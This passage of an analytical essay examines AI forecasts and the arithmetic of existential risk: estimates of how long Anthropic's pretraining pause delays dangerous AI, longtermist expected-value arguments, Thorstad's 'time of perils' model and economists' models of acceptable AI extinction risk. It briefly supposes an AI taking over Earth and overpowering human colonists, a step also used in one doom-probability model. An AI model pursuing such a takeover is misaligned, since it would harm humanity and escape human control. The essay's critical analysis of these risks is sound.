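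They were admirably open about the failure. They listed possible explanations, said they had reached no strong conclusions, and asked readers to correct them. But they kept runs to which the model had assigned very low probability, and the model had been wrong for reasons they couldn't identify. This forecast would also be harder for an outsider to correct than the one from 2025. titotal needed only the code for that one, but the most important input is now METR's estimate, which is hard for outsiders to check because of Anthropic's redactions.

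### Two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

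The next day, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave a very different figure. According to the project's modelling, the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thought was slightly too low.

The main assumption behind the figure is that Anthropic's other research continues. The researchers keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the delayed model can use whatever they find during the delay. The company loses only the extra speed the new model would have given them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model would have made their research 6% faster. A six-week delay would then set them back 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days. If it would have made them 50% faster, the loss would be three weeks. The loss also depends on how much of the research can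 go ahead without a new pretraining run.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest forecasting model to study a related proposal from Amodei that companies should wait before using a new AI model in their own research. In their results, waiting 60 days after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37. They explain that the delays are small because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their work shows that people outside the project can run its forecasting model and get results broadly in line with Lifland's, but it can't show that the forecasting model is right, since they used the same one.

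Nobody seems to have directly contested the estimate of two to three days in the first few days after Lifland published it. Amodei's "very substantial" doesn't contradict it, because he was comparing six weeks with the gap between competitors, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous systems will arrive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post came closer to objecting, by pointing out that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Losing those researchers will slow capabilities work, so an estimate for the pretraining delay alone would understate the total effect of Anthropic's measures.

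The figure also doesn't measure what Anthropic might gain from the time. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only three days. Lifland's team wants a much longer pause, so a small number suits its argument, although the assumption that research continues fairly describes what Anthropic announced.

The figure's precision is harder to defend. It comes from the project's modelling three weeks after the forecasters reported that their model had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. That speedup determines how far waiting for a new AI model sets research back. To correct the estimate, an outsider would need to know how much faster Anthropic's researchers work with each new model, and would run into the same redactions.

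## Do huge stakes put expected-value arguments beyond dispute?

Forecasters who disagree about when AI will reach some ability can wait to see who was right, but one argument for reducing the risk of extinction hardly seems to need a forecast. The argument is that so many people could live in the future that even a minute reduction in the risk looks better than anything else a donor could fund. Philosophers who accept such arguments are often called longtermists, because they think effects on the far future should mostly decide what we do now.

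The argument goes back to a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984, between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because nobody would be left to have descendants. In 2013 Bostrom put numbers on the difference. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, and each of them lives for a century, then 10<sup>16</sup> people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is therefore worth

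10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives,

or a hundred million. Among the eight billion people alive today, the same cut saves about 80.

If a critic answers that the real reduction is a thousand times smaller, that still leaves 100,000 lives. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) uses the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure of $3,000 to save a life with vitamin A supplements. At that price, saving 100,000 lives would cost about $300 million. If the critic persists, the advocate can raise the number of lives at stake. Bostrom also considered a future in which simulated minds live a total of 10<sup>54</sup> years.

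The calculation can be hard to challenge because nobody can measure a change of 10<sup>−8</sup> in the risk of extinction. A critic can't show that the true figure is 10<sup>−20</sup>, but an advocate can't show that it is 10<sup>−8</sup> either, or even that the risk goes down. Suppose 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, and a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it saves two million lives. If we swap the percentages, it loses two million. Multiplying by 10<sup>16</sup> makes the choice between 51% and 49% look very important, but it gives no reason to pick either one.

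### The price of refusing a gamble

Many people feel that a tiny probability shouldn't decide what to do. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson disagreed in 2022, defending what critics call fanaticism, the view that a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, is better than a sure benefit if the prize is big enough.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas worked out the consequences of refusing. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. The next exchange offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of winning it, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and the person almost certainly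 dies that night.

Anyone who wants to avoid this can either turn down one of the trades, giving up a far larger prize to escape a tiny extra risk, or accept each trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, which means giving up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas present this as a paradox and don't claim that following expected value is right. Wilkinson adds that if value has a ceiling, an extra life counts for less the more good the universe already contains, so a donor might have to find out how happy people were in the ancient Indus Valley before choosing a charity.

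Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that we should ignore very small probabilities, however large the stakes. Someone who always maximises expected value will hand their wallet to any stranger who promises a large enough reward, and then do the same for the next stranger. Monton put his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion.

That threshold wouldn't stop Bostrom's argument, because 10<sup>−8</sup> is some 20 million times higher. If ten million donors could each cut the risk of extinction by 10<sup>−8</sup>, together they would cut it by ten percentage points, but under a threshold high enough to stop the argument, each of them would regard their own contribution as worthless. I don't expect either side to give way soon, but a critic of Bostrom doesn't need them to, because the 10<sup>16</sup> figure depends on a separate premise that the critic can dispute.

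### Why a high risk can lower the value of safety

For 10<sup>16</sup> people to live, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) examines what happens if the present danger never goes away. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In the model, each century humanity survives is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. An action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and doesn't affect later centuries.

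1. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, then has a chance of 1 − *r* of getting the next one, (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> of the one after, and so on. These add up to *v*/*r*.
3. The action is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk, *r*, cancels out when calculating the gain from the action. If *v* is 1, *r* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, the action adds 0.02 to the chance of survival. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If *r* is 0.002 instead, the action adds a hundredth as much to the chance of survival, but survival is worth a hundred times more, so the gain is the same.

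Bostrom assumed an absolute reduction in risk, and a high risk per century weakens that argument more than one based on a relative reduction. If the risk is 20% every century, cutting this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> adds 10<sup>−8</sup> × 5 centuries to humanity's expected future. At a billion people a century, that is 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

If the risk is instead 20% this century and then vanishes for a million centuries, the extra chance of survival is still 0.02. But survival is now worth about a million centuries, so the gain is about 20,000 centuries. That is 200,000 times the earlier answer, and the only change is the assumption that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils". Thorstad also calculated intermediate cases, in which a 20% risk lasts for a while and then falls to a lower level.

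| Risk per century afterwards | Gain if the danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

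People who think the danger is high therefore need a reason to expect it to fall soon and by a lot. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000, and a superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk fades. But consumption causes the risk in that model, whereas the people who are most worried blame new technology.

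In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Someone who expects AI either to kill us or to keep us safe relies on this argument. The model doesn't refute them, but it shows what they have to defend, and they can discuss that without estimating how many people will live in the next billion years. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a forum post about another of Thorstad's papers, reports his wider complaint that leading models omit important parameters, "mislocating debates" as a result.

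### How long would the benefit last?

One reply to Thorstad is that the constant risk could be much lower. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum post, compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year with the view of another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, that this is at least ten times too high. A reader who finds both equally credible should average the lifespans they imply for humanity, rather than the rates themselves. Humanity lasts 1,000 years on average at 0.1% a year, and 10,000 years at 0.01%. These average 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure.

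The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Someone who gives a million safe centuries only a 1% chance still values Thorstad's action at about 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 centuries, which is 2,000 times its value under constant risk. His argument therefore works better against people who have assumed a safe future without noticing than against those who think such a future is unlikely but possible. The post also quotes Beckstead's view that giving humanity a very low chance of surviving for a billion years would be overconfident. If that is right, longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities.

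Tarsney compares two ways for a donor to spend $1 million. One is vitamin A supplements, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work that makes humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years. For a cautious estimate of the increase, Tarsney supposes that everyone on Earth together could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point if they worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years. The donation buys 20,000 of the 10<sup>16</sup> working hours available, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

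The donation's value depends on *r*, the yearly chance, after the first thousand years, that some event wipes out the difference it made. For example, a later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or another civilisation might have replaced humans if they had died out. If people stay on Earth and together live six billion healthy years each year, the donation is worth 0.00012 years of healthy life annually. It would take 83 million years to match the vitamin A, so *r* has to be below about one in 83 million. If people settle other stars, the benefit keeps growing, and *r* only has to be below about one in 7,400. A risk of 20% a century is roughly one in 450 a year, which is too high in both cases.

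Tarsney deliberately chose pessimistic inputs. If the donation raises the chance of survival by 10<sup>−10</sup> and the solar system comes to hold a hundred times as much wellbeing, *r* can be as high as 0.6% a year even if no one settles other stars.

Nobody knows *r*, and allowing for that changes the result again. In the version with space settlement, the donation is worth about a millionth as much as the vitamin A if *r* is one in 100, and about 450 billion times as much if *r* is one in 100 million. Someone who is nearly certain of the first figure but gives the second a one-in-a-million chance must value the donation at 450,000 times the vitamin A. Tarsney calls probabilities like this "Pascalian", and concludes that the case for longtermism may need either plausible but non-obvious empirical claims or a tolerance for fanaticism. This revives the dispute between Wilkinson and Monton,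 but a reader can now see that the result depends on the small chance given to the lower value of *r*.

### What economists would risk

Economists who model extinction from AI weigh that risk against the wealth AI might create. Their answers depend heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, a parameter that climate economists call η and Charles Jones of Stanford calls γ.

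In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. Jones values a year of life in the United States at $250,000, about six times average annual consumption per person. Running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

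If γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, because the first year's loss of 12% would exceed its gain of 10%. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up".

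A second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. When γ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. This result also means that a huge prize can be an argument for building dangerous AI as easily as against it. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives in the same way, which is why a lower death rate makes such a difference. Jones points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than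 the death of 10% of the population, which anyone who agrees with Parfit will object to.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, explained the model to non-economists and extended it. In August 2025, Houlden added a notice that the code for one table, on how long to pause AI, had contained an error. The corrected results support a pause in some cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits. They would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction if γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI brings growth of 30% a year. One sentence in the April 2026 version gives this figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% if γ is 1.

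The 0.28% limit depends on the assumption that someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. When γ is 1.5, a person's share of the highest possible wellbeing is 1 − 1/√*C*, where *C* is consumption divided by the minimum needed to survive. Setting today's *C* to 47,000 in the formulas reproduces the published limits. The average person then already has 99.5% of the highest possible wellbeing, so AI could add almost nothing. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, today's share would be 85%, and the same formulas would give a limit of about 9%. Growiec and Prettner call their results robust, but they vary γ, the discount rate and the growth rate without varying this minimum.

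They also need a probability of doom, which their model can't supply. They take well-known people's estimates from the website of PauseAI, a campaign group, and make up probabilities for the separate steps that give roughly the same totals. They say clearly that these probabilities are only illustrations, but they use them to argue that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate, which puts the chance of doom below 0.01%, they think society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year.

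That calculation assumes an AI takeover has already happened, then gives a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction later, or about 2% altogether. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of LeCun's view, the takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening, so the overall risk is about 0.01%. The 10% is therefore the price of avoiding a risk about 200 times as large as the one in that illustration. A sceptic can work this out because Growiec and Prettner wrote down their steps.

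### An error of ten billion

Changing one assumption at a time is a useful test for some of these models. Doubling the yearly risk in Jones's model changes the result from 40 years of AI to none, and assuming in Thorstad's model that the danger will pass turns a modest benefit into an enormous one.

Bostrom's calculation with simulated minds does badly on this test. He gave the 10<sup>54</sup> years of life a 1% chance of being possible, and considered cutting the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−20</sup>. He valued this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10<sup>20</sup>. But

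10<sup>54</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>32</sup> years of life,

or 10<sup>30</sup> lives of a century each. His answer is ten billion times smaller than his own inputs imply, and it makes no difference, because no other charity could compete with either number. If an engineer's estimate of a flood were wrong by that much, somebody would have to redesign the dam. A critic gains nothing by correcting Bostrom's arithmetic, and would do better to ask how humanity is supposed to survive long enough for all those people to be born.
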